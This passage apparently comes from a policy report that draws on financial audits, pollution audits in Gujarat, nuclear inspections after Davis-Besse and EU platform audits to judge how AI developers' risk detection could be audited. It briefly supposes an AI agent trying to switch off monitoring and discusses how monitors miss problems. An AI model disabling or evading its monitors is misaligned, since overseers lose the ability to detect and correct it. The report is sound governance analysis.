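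Many of the faults concern the testing of internal controls. Some auditors tested a control partway through the year and then made no further inquiries before year-end. Others didn't consider whether the person operating a control had complete information, which is a failure to test its design. Auditors also repeatedly made mistakes in testing controls that depend on someone's review. For example, a manager might approve the growth forecast behind a valuation, and the auditor would accept the approval without evaluating how the manager had checked the forecast.

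An engineer who reviews a monitor's flags at an AI developer operates the same kind of control. If trained auditors with detailed standards accept such sign-offs at listed companies, the first auditors of AI developers probably will too.

### Better audits or gentler inspections

The sharp fall in audit deficiencies in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY's deficiency rate dropped from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent.

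George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of the Big Four's improvement in PCAOB inspections. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kramer puts the odds that chance produced the improvement at 1 in 14,000. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The dates on the four firms' reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier they were all the same. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

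Enforcement slowed. In 2025, the PCAOB finalized 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research. The trend was different outside the United States. In a worldwide survey of audit regulators, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 34% to 35%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026).

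The PCAOB's own figures don't fully fit either explanation. The smaller American firms' rates fell further than they should have if the board had protected only the Big Four, and the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose, which shouldn't have happened if inspectors had gone easier on everyone. Some of the improvement is probably real, since rates at the largest firms were already falling in 2024, under the previous board, but nobody outside the PCAOB can say how much.

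Judging auditors by a deficiency rate requires trusting the inspector who produces it. Illinois has no inspector who reopens a sample of AI audits to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

### Laws that make companies plan

Sarbanes-Oxley deals with errors in accounts. Pollution planning laws are closer to the AI statutes because they make a company study the physical hazards of its own operations. Under a law Massachusetts passed in 1989, plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their use every year. Every two years they must also work out how they could use less and write a plan, which a state-licensed planner certifies, but they don't have to carry it out.

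*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by the economist Lori Bennear, tests whether planning laws reduce pollution. It uses federal data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in 14 states that had these laws, including Massachusetts, with those in other states. Plants under a planning law reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to the others and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years.

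The duty to plan had some effect even though companies could ignore their own plans. That freedom may even have helped, by removing the disincentive to look that Coglianese and Lazer described. A Massachusetts plant that found an expensive improvement could include it in the plan without carrying it out, so an honest study did not commit it to further spending. AI developers have less freedom because the state laws require them to follow the frameworks they publish.

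The effect may have faded because plants found the cheap improvements first, or because managers began copying the previous plan. The first explanation would matter less in AI, where each new model can bring new risks to find, but managers could copy old plans in any industry.

The data have a serious weakness because plants estimate their own releases and stop reporting a chemical once they use less of it than a set amount. A plant whose use drops from just above that amount to just below it therefore seems to have cut its releases to zero. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases. The states that passed planning laws may also have differed from other states in ways the comparison didn't capture. The laws probably reduced pollution, though perhaps by less than 30%.

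### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived the punitive part of a company's fine if the company finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and fixes it. Companies that use the policy also commit to looking for violations in future.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

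The first two results are consistent, even though surveillance and threats are both forms of pressure. A manager who signs up to escape a particular threat has what he wanted once the threat goes away. Routine inspections continue, and managers who want to comply anyway can still do so for their own reasons. The inspections also reassure these managers that competitors aren't saving money by cheating.

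Regulators didn't choose which facilities to inspect at random, so other differences between the facilities could explain these results. Still, the results fit Christine Parker's view of what outside pressure can achieve. They also suggest that the discount in Kaplow and Shavell's model will do little by itself to improve the companies that most need it.

### Why many staff reports can be a good sign

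Most large American companies have a hotline or website where employees can report misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether more reports mean worse conduct, as a board might well assume if the number doubled. They used data from Navex, a company that runs such hotlines, covering more than 1.2 million reports from over 900 listed American companies.

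Companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less when they did. In an article for managers, Stubben and Welch report that hotline use one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth.

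The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them employees report. Suppose one company has 100 problems in a year and its employees report 10% of them, while another has 40 problems and its employees report 60%. The second company receives 24 reports and the first only 10. The first company appears to have fewer problems, but it has 90 that its managers haven't heard about, compared with 16 at the second.

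Reports also let managers deal with a problem while it is still small. An employee who gets no response may go to a regulator or a lawyer instead. But the study can't establish that the hotline itself prevented lawsuits, because good managers may both encourage reports and run the rest of the company well. Every company in the sample had also bought its hotline from the same vendor, and the estimated effect on lawsuits is modest.

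A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a low number of hotline reports as reassuring or reward a high one. Banks file large numbers of suspicious activity reports partly to protect themselves, and an AI developer could similarly encourage trivial complaints if officials praised it for having many. The regulator would learn more from how serious the reports are, how many the company investigates and what it changes afterwards. If a developer has a thousand safety staff and its directors see no reports for a year, the directors should ask whether staff trust the hotline.

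### Why AI risk detection is harder to audit than accounts

Long before Sarbanes-Oxley, accountants had agreed on most of what makes a set of accounts correct. The PCAOB has a standard for auditing the controls, and management must name the framework it used to evaluate them, as the textbook chapter *Disclosure of Internal Controls* explains. Two competent auditors who examine the same control will often disagree about how serious a flaw is, but they apply the same test. An AI auditor in Illinois, by contrast, will work mainly from a framework the developer wrote for itself. If one developer promises to review every flag within 24 hours and another promises "appropriate monitoring", an auditor could find the first in breach and the second compliant, even though the first catches far more problems.

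Financial records also have counterparts outside the company. If a company claims to have $40 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. A sale should appear as cash or as a customer's debt, and the auditor can write to the customer to check. Auditors can fail at this, as they did with Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion, but the method exists. If an AI developer's log contains no attempt by an agent to switch off monitoring, there may be no outside party who can confirm that none occurred. Records of computing use can show how many sessions took place, but not what the agents were trying to do.

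Accounting errors also tend to come out eventually. A company that reports invented profits may run out of cash, or a new finance chief may find the discrepancy. The resulting restatements allowed Rice and Weber to count the companies that had given no warning. But a dangerous capability that a developer's tests miss may stay hidden because nobody happens to exploit it, or it may come out only when someone is hurt.

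There are also very few developers to study. If ten developers are covered for five years, and a missed risk is discovered in 4% of those developer-years, researchers will have two cases. Two cases are too few for any statistical method to show whether audited developers do better than the rest.

A developer that keeps its logs could produce something like a restatement without waiting for an accident. Suppose it searches last year's sessions again with a better monitor and finds 50 serious problems, only 20 of which the old monitor had flagged. The old monitor then missed at least 60% of the serious problems, since the new one will have missed some too.

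## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

Rice and Weber found that companies that paid their auditors more for other work were less likely to admit weak controls, but companies also choose their auditors, so the money may not be the reason. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating the cause. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how a random half of a group of industrial plants got their pollution auditors, then measured the effects on audit reports and pollution.

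### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke. At the time of the experiment, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to get a new certificate from the board every two years and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't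 have taken all the required samples. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

### What happened when plants no longer chose their auditors

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them, the control group. The other 233, the treatment group, got a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

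- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not when they would happen.
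- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

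Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. The legal limit for particulate matter in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met it, and they put 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring anything.

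| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit. The improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at treatment plants than at control plants.

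About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they think those readings were genuine.

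The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The board's penalties probably explain this, since they made an honest audit a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board usually threatened to close it or cut off its electricity. It took such steps in less than 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit by less than half.

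### What the combined treatment can't show

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors who got higher fees without any checks could keep the money. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random would still invent readings if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

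There is some weaker evidence about two parts of the treatment, pay for accuracy and back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to control plants, just as pay for accuracy began. But every auditor in the treatment group got the new terms at the same time, so anything else that changed for them then could have contributed. Audit firms also reported more accurately at control plants after a recent back-check, presumably because they realized that someone might check again. There is no similar evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or the central pool, so a legislature that copied only those two features couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

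The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. In January 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for its regular audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, an account by 3ie, which funded the study. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020.

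India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later reviewed reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that auditors' air readings didn't match those from the board's inspections and continuous sensors, and that the board hadn't questioned the auditors about missing data. The review suggests that the board was again failing to follow up. The state had cut the board's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, although the number of permits the board had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. The review doesn't show that the reform failed, because the sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment, and honest readings from different days can differ.

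### Why doubling inspections changed little

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a second experiment with the board, this time on its own inspectors (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution fell only slightly, mostly because plants that would have been just over the limit moved to just under it.

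*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, reports that most plants had installed the pollution controls the board required, and that the controls worked well when plants ran them. But many plants didn't run them enough. An inspector who only checked that a filter was installed would have missed this.

The board could be harsh, but it saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, many of which it already knew about. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The extra random inspections found more plants at one or two times the limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times. A plant moderately over the limit could therefore expect little penalty from another inspection.

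Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison. The board also had poor information, since it had to judge a whole year's pollution from a couple of visits of about half an hour each.

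Assigning auditors at random helped because a plant has a reason to pick a lenient one. The board, however, was using what it knew to find the worst polluters, so choosing plants at random wasted inspections. Letting a regulator choose its targets could still go wrong if companies bribed or lobbied it.

The researchers favor milder penalties that are applied reliably, such as a tax on each unit of pollution. This would require much better measurement, perhaps from sensors that send readings straight to the board. But Indian pollution limits refer to measurements taken in person, so the law might have to change before the board could punish a plant based on sensor readings.

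Random inspections can work better elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* estimates that American workplace safety inspections that the regulator assigned at random reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over the following five years. It also estimates that choosing workplaces by predicted benefit would have prevented 66% more injuries at the inspected sites. The Gujarat result is therefore best read as a warning about inspections that rarely lead to consequences, rather than about inspections in general.

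### Assigning and paying AI auditors

Illinois's SB 315 lets an AI developer choose and pay its auditor, subject to some independence rules. Gujarat's old safeguards failed even though they included a limit on how long an audit firm could keep a client. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the client even if this year's fee is fixed.

Calling the auditor a "third party", as Illinois does, doesn't remove that incentive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, reserves the term for auditors whom the audited organization does not hire. Illinois developers hire their own auditors, so by that definition the auditors are external but not third-party.

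A state could copy Gujarat's assignment and payment rules without solving any technical problem in AI. A public body could assign the auditors, as some reformers propose, and pay them from a fund that every large developer pays into, much as New York funds its AI office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading developers, does not go this far. It recommends standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for favorable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

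Random assignment would be harder with few qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the first year, and more auditors applied for the new scheme than it could use. If a state has only three firms that can audit a frontier developer, and one already advises that developer, the draw is between the other two. The state will hesitate to ban either for bad work because it will need both next year. An auditor would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn, as they do with a large company's books.

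### Repeating an AI auditor's work

A back-check in Gujarat measured the same pollutant a second time, and the result could be compared with a legal limit. Some AI audit evidence can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a monitor reads 80% of agent sessions, a second auditor can recount them. Stored logs have an advantage over smoke because emissions may really change in the ten days before the back-check, while a saved session stays the same unless the developer alters or deletes it.

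The small number of developers matters less here than when comparing accident rates, because one audit contains many decisions that someone else can check. Suppose an auditor approves an engineer's decisions to close 400 flags from a monitor. A second reviewer rereads 80 of the flags, chosen at random, and finds that 8 should have gone to the head of safety. That suggests about 40 of the 400 were wrongly closed, and the state would have good reason to question the auditor's work.

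The checks should cover work done before anyone announced the audit. Plants in both groups of the Gujarat experiment knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. An AI developer could similarly have its engineers read flags more carefully during an audit, so flags from earlier months would better show how it usually handles them.

Other parts of an AI audit have no measurement comparable to a smoke reading. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a test can reveal a dangerous ability, or whether the head of safety really has the authority to stop a launch. Paying auditors to agree with a back-checker on such questions would reward them for guessing the back-checker's opinion. Paying for accuracy probably suits only counts, repeated tests and decisions with fairly clear right answers.

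### The penalty behind the audit

Gujarat's plants were small, with capital investment below about $2 million each, and their regulator was powerful by comparison. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants at least once. Truthful audits changed behavior at the plants where the threat of a cutoff was most serious.

The American state laws threaten large AI developers with much weaker penalties. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Even if an honest auditor documented serious failings at such a company, its managers might be no more worried than those of a Gujarat plant slightly over its pollution limit. The EU's much larger fines could have the same weakness if officials saved them for the very worst cases.

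Publishing audit reports could put some of the missing pressure on developers. Gujarat kept its audit reports from the public, but Illinois will require developers to publish theirs, with redactions. If a report showed that half the flags went unread, the developer could lose customers, or the attorney general could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. Either could hurt the developer more than the fine, but only if the auditor had counted the unread flags and the developer had not redacted the number.

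## Inspection records: how nuclear regulators test a plant's own problem reporting

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, permanently stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, whereas Gujarat's pollution inspectors saw each plant only briefly. These resident inspectors can watch how staff deal with problems from day to day. The NRC also has a written procedure for testing whether staff find and fix the plant's faults.

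### What a plant must do with a problem

Criterion XVI of the NRC's quality assurance rules requires US nuclear plants to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, defects and faulty parts. If a condition is significant, the plant must also find its cause, keep the condition from happening again and report it to management.

Nuclear plants handle their own problem reports through a corrective action program. In a typical program, any worker who notices a problem, such as white crust under a valve, can file a report. Reviewers rank the report by its importance to safety, and operators check whether the valve can still do its job. An engineer looks for the cause, perhaps a worn seal, and finds out whether other valves have the same fault. Staff then track the repair until someone confirms that it worked.

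A plant's problem reports can look complete even when its reporting program is failing. Workers may not bother to report small leaks, reviewers may rank a serious leak as routine, and managers may close a report once someone has scheduled the repair.

### How inspectors test the program

NRC inspectors follow the current version of procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026). They test a plant's problem reporting most directly during the NRC's other inspections, where they spend 10% to 15% of their time on problem reporting. An inspector examining a pump, for example, notes any faults and then checks whether the plant had already recorded them. If inspectors find 20 faults in a year and plant staff had reported only 12 of them, staff missed or ignored the other 8. This gives a rough miss rate without waiting for an accident, but it leaves out any fault that inspectors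 also fail to recognize.

Twice a year, inspectors look for trends in the official reports and in lists that staff keep elsewhere, such as maintenance backlogs, repeat repairs and workarounds (steps operators take to cope with an unfixed fault). Repeated work orders for the same part, or a loosened acceptance limit, can indicate that staff have come to accept a fault instead of fixing it.

Each year, inspectors also study in depth at least seven problems drawn largely from the plant's own reports. They can check whether staff ranked each problem correctly and found the right cause, and whether the repair fixed the fault. If the plant postponed a repair, they can ask whether anyone assessed the risk of waiting.

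Every three years, a team of two inspectors takes a wider sample. For some slow-developing problems, such as corrosion, the sample goes back at least five years. The inspectors may walk through a safety system to compare the equipment with the records. They also compare their conclusions with the plant's own reviews of its program.

Inspectors can interview staff about whether they feel free to raise concerns. They talk mostly to people who aren't supervisors, and ask whether filing a report is worth the time, whether a supervisor has to approve it, and how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule. Everyone in a group interview has the same rank, presumably so that nobody has to speak in front of a boss. Inspectors can't learn these things from a written policy against retaliation, although frightened employees may not be candid in interviews either.

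It may be a warning sign when a department reports no problems, which fits what Stubben and Welch found about staff hotlines. But if complaints that employees take directly to the NRC jump to twice the industry average, staff may have stopped trusting the plant's own channels.

### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a corrective action program and resident inspectors, and still came close to a serious accident. Reactors of its type cool their fuel with water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel was made of carbon steel more than six inches thick, with nozzles through it for the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, the escaping water turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid does little damage, but tests had shown that a wet solution could eat away about four inches of carbon steel a year.

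In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. Acid had eaten through the steel next to it, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. While the reactor was running, only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick had held back the cooling water there, at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, a pressure it was not designed to hold. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and had to rely on its emergency systems.

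An NRC task force concluded that the plant could have prevented this. Its findings, in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, include years of warnings from the plant's own records:

| When | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-colored deposits near a nozzle; the camera could reach only 50% to 60% of the lid | Kept the report open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid was harmless |
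| 1998 | More deposits, a larger share of them red or brown | Blamed old leaks from the flanges above the lid |
| 1998 to 2001 | Boric acid clogging the air coolers | Cleaned the coolers 28 times |
| From May 1999 | Fine rust on the filters of the radiation monitors, which a laboratory traced to a probable small steam leak | Installed extra air filters, moved the sampling points and got the NRC to relax a rule on monitors that were out of service |
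| 2000 | "Mountains" of deposits on the lid | Washed the lid but left deposits near the center |

By 1998 the flanges had almost stopped leaking but the deposits kept growing, so staff should have suspected the nozzles. The plant met the legal limit of one gallon a minute for unexplained leakage while acid destroyed the lid, because a leak too small to measure directly was enough to do the damage.

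Boric acid had already corroded a valve at the plant in 1998. Managers responded by training technical staff to recognize red or brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel, and the course's final test included a question about it. But some of the people who later worked on cleaning the lid hadn't taken the course, and some who had taken it didn't understand what the color meant.

The plant's quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid in 2000. They had read a report about the cleaning but hadn't watched it, inspected the lid or seen the videotapes, which showed that deposits remained.

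### What the NRC's inspectors missed

NRC staff knew about most of these symptoms. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000 but didn't investigate or tell his supervisor. A visiting inspector reviewed one of the plant's reports about the deposits and judged the response appropriate. That inspector was at the plant the same week its staff filmed the lid covered in acid. A supervisor in the regional office logged the clogged coolers and filters for about three years and normally raised such matters at daily meetings, but no manager ordered a closer inspection.

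The regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was busy with more troubled plants. The NRC had also agreed with the industry in 1993 that workers would notice a leaking nozzle before it did serious damage, but it had not verified how well plants looked for such leaks. Inspectors who shared this belief had little reason to treat the deposits as urgent.

The NRC nearly forced an earlier discovery. After other plants found dangerous cracks in their nozzles in 2001, it asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the reactor's next refueling, the following spring. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the reactor down, but then accepted FirstEnergy's case for running it until 16 February 2002.

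### Penalties and repairs

That case rested partly on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million in return for deferred prosecution, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The company also paid a $5.45 million civil penalty, partly for failing to run its corrective action program properly.

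Juries convicted two men of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it, and acquitted a third. The two convicted men got probation and fines of $7,500 and $4,500. The NRC ordered five-year bans from nuclear work for four people. One accepted the ban and two settled. The fourth was one of the two convicted men, but a licensing board overturned his ban because the NRC had not shown that he knew his information was false. Even with a detailed paper trail, it was hard to establish what each person had known.

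The shutdown probably cost FirstEnergy more than the penalties did. The NRC didn't allow the reactor to restart until 2004, and then required yearly assessments by outsiders for five years.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two (the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). In 2003 the NRC revised procedure 71152 so that inspectors would look harder at problems left unsolved for years. It also set up a clearinghouse for failure reports from all plants, trained inspectors on boric acid, and later added checks on safety culture. Plants with lids prone to cracking had to inspect them directly, using methods that can find cracks before they leak.

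In 2010 one of these mandatory inspections found flaws in 24 nozzles on Davis-Besse's replacement lid, before acid had weakened the steel. The test examined every nozzle whether or not anyone suspected a leak, whereas inspectors in the 1990s had relied on people to interpret deposits correctly.

### What this oversight requires

Before the recent cuts, routine inspections took about 2,000 hours a year at each site, roughly one person's working year. The work requires engineers who can challenge a plant's estimate of how fast steel corrodes. Inspectors also use models of each plant's accident risks to decide which of its many reports to examine.

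The NRC can suspend a plant's license or order it to shut down, and a reactor that isn't running earns nothing. This is a much stronger threat than a fine of a few million dollars, but it is so drastic that regulators may hesitate to use it, as they did in 2001.

Inspectors can also draw on decades of shared failure data from the NRC, equipment suppliers and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Such data help only if people use them. Plants had been reporting damage from leaking coolant for more than 30 years before 2002, and a French reactor had a cracked nozzle in 1991, but some managers and staff at Davis-Besse didn't know that acid had damaged reactor lids elsewhere. American states have no comparable failure data for AI, and no inspectors stationed at developers to compare incident logs with what happens there.

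### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order pressed the NRC to make its inspections more efficient and less burdensome. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples instead of the usual average. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) then proposed cutting routine inspection by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year per site to 1,245.

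King, the NRC's executive director for operations, argued that plants had become safer because events that could have led to a severe accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000 and sudden reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. These declines are better evidence of safety than a drop in inspectors' findings, which could simply reflect less inspection. King conceded that nobody can use these figures to calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs, and that with smaller inspections, inspectors might miss hidden faults or notice a decline later.

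King also wanted to drop the regular team inspection of problem reporting. In ten years, inspectors using procedure 71152 had made 972 findings, more than under any other procedure. Twelve reached White, the second-lowest of four levels of seriousness, and none of those came from the team inspection. This is a fair argument for giving resident inspectors more of the work. But a team that catches a failing program early should produce mostly minor findings, so the low ranking of its findings doesn't show that the team was useless.

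Marzano (2026) warned in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that ending the team inspection while making other cuts could make a proactive process reactive. The commission kept the inspection but made it smaller and less frequent (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The revised procedure took effect on 1 September 2026, replacing the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023).

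| | Before | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | About 250 hours every two years | 64 to 81 hours every three years |
| Team size | Four | Two |
| Problems studied in depth each year | 4 to 8 | 7 to 9 |
| Hours budgeted for those problems | About 71 to 77 | 90 to 110 |
| Review of whether staff feel free to raise concerns | Part of the team inspection | Optional |

The team inspection and the in-depth studies together now take between 111 and 137 hours a year, down from about 200. The team now examines only the corrective action program. Obadina and Siwy explain in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that reviews of the plant's audits, its use of other plants' experience and whether its staff feel free to raise concerns have become optional yearly samples. Resident inspectors can still choose to interview staff about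 retaliation, but if employees are afraid to speak, inspectors may hear nothing that prompts them to ask.

The commission also raised the threshold for a formal finding. A fault that reduces a safety margin but leaves the equipment working will now usually count as minor. Plants must still correct minor faults, but fewer faults will appear as findings in public reports, where outsiders could notice a pattern. The deposits at Davis-Besse might have counted as minor until someone discovered the leak beneath them. King's plan also reduced the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion.

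The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2013), an earlier version of the procedure, stated the premise that weak problem reporting will lead to performance problems that other inspections or the plant's safety statistics will reveal. The smaller program now relies more heavily on that premise. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors under NRC oversight were in the top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. That supports King's case for fewer hours, although the NRC also rated Davis-Besse highly while acid was dissolving its reactor's lid. NRC staff aim to finish assessing the effects of the cuts by December 2028.

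## Audits and outside reviews of technology companies so far

Most of the outsiders who have checked technology companies' risk processes are auditors the company pays or researchers it agrees to let in. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work for the regulator, and a plant can't turn them away. The largest set of published results comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) has since 2023 required the biggest online platforms to look for the risks they create and to pay for a yearly audit.

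### How the Digital Services Act audits work

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them, while national authorities deal with smaller ones. The designated services include some from Meta and Google, as well as TikTok, X, Temu, AliExpress and Pornhub.

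Article 34 contains the detection duty. At least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks, a company must "diligently" identify and assess the systemic risks that come from the design or use of its service. These risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to public debate, elections or public security
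- harm to children, public health or people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly holds an AI developer to whatever measures it chose for its own framework.

Article 37 requires the company to hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it meets these and the act's other duties. The auditor can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. It may remove confidential material from the published report, but the Commission receives the complete version. Illinois's AI law, by contrast, also allows redactions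 in the material that state officials see.

The Commission's audit rules of 2024 require auditors to reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, about each duty. Auditors are expected to test the company's controls and, where necessary, its algorithms, as well as read its documents. The conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one of 40 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that fails all 40, so the conclusions on individual duties are much more informative.

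If the auditor gives any opinion other than positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead.

These rules go further than Illinois's audit clause because the auditor has to assess whether the company looked diligently and whether its measures work. But the act doesn't define how much looking is diligent. The company supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an auditor who finds a benchmark too weak can still give a positive conclusion with comments. For example, if a platform defines "timely" handling of a complaint as within seven days, an auditor can confirm that staff met that deadline in 98% of cases without establishing whether seven days is fast enough.

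### What the auditors concluded

Large accounting and consulting firms do much of this work. EY has audited Google and Meta, for example, and KPMG has audited TikTok. In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same company. Their caution is understandable, but it left the public without an auditor's view on whether the companies had met those duties.

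Companies began publishing their 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports in late November. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) compared the documents available by 1 December and cautioned that they don't establish whether the companies keep users safe.

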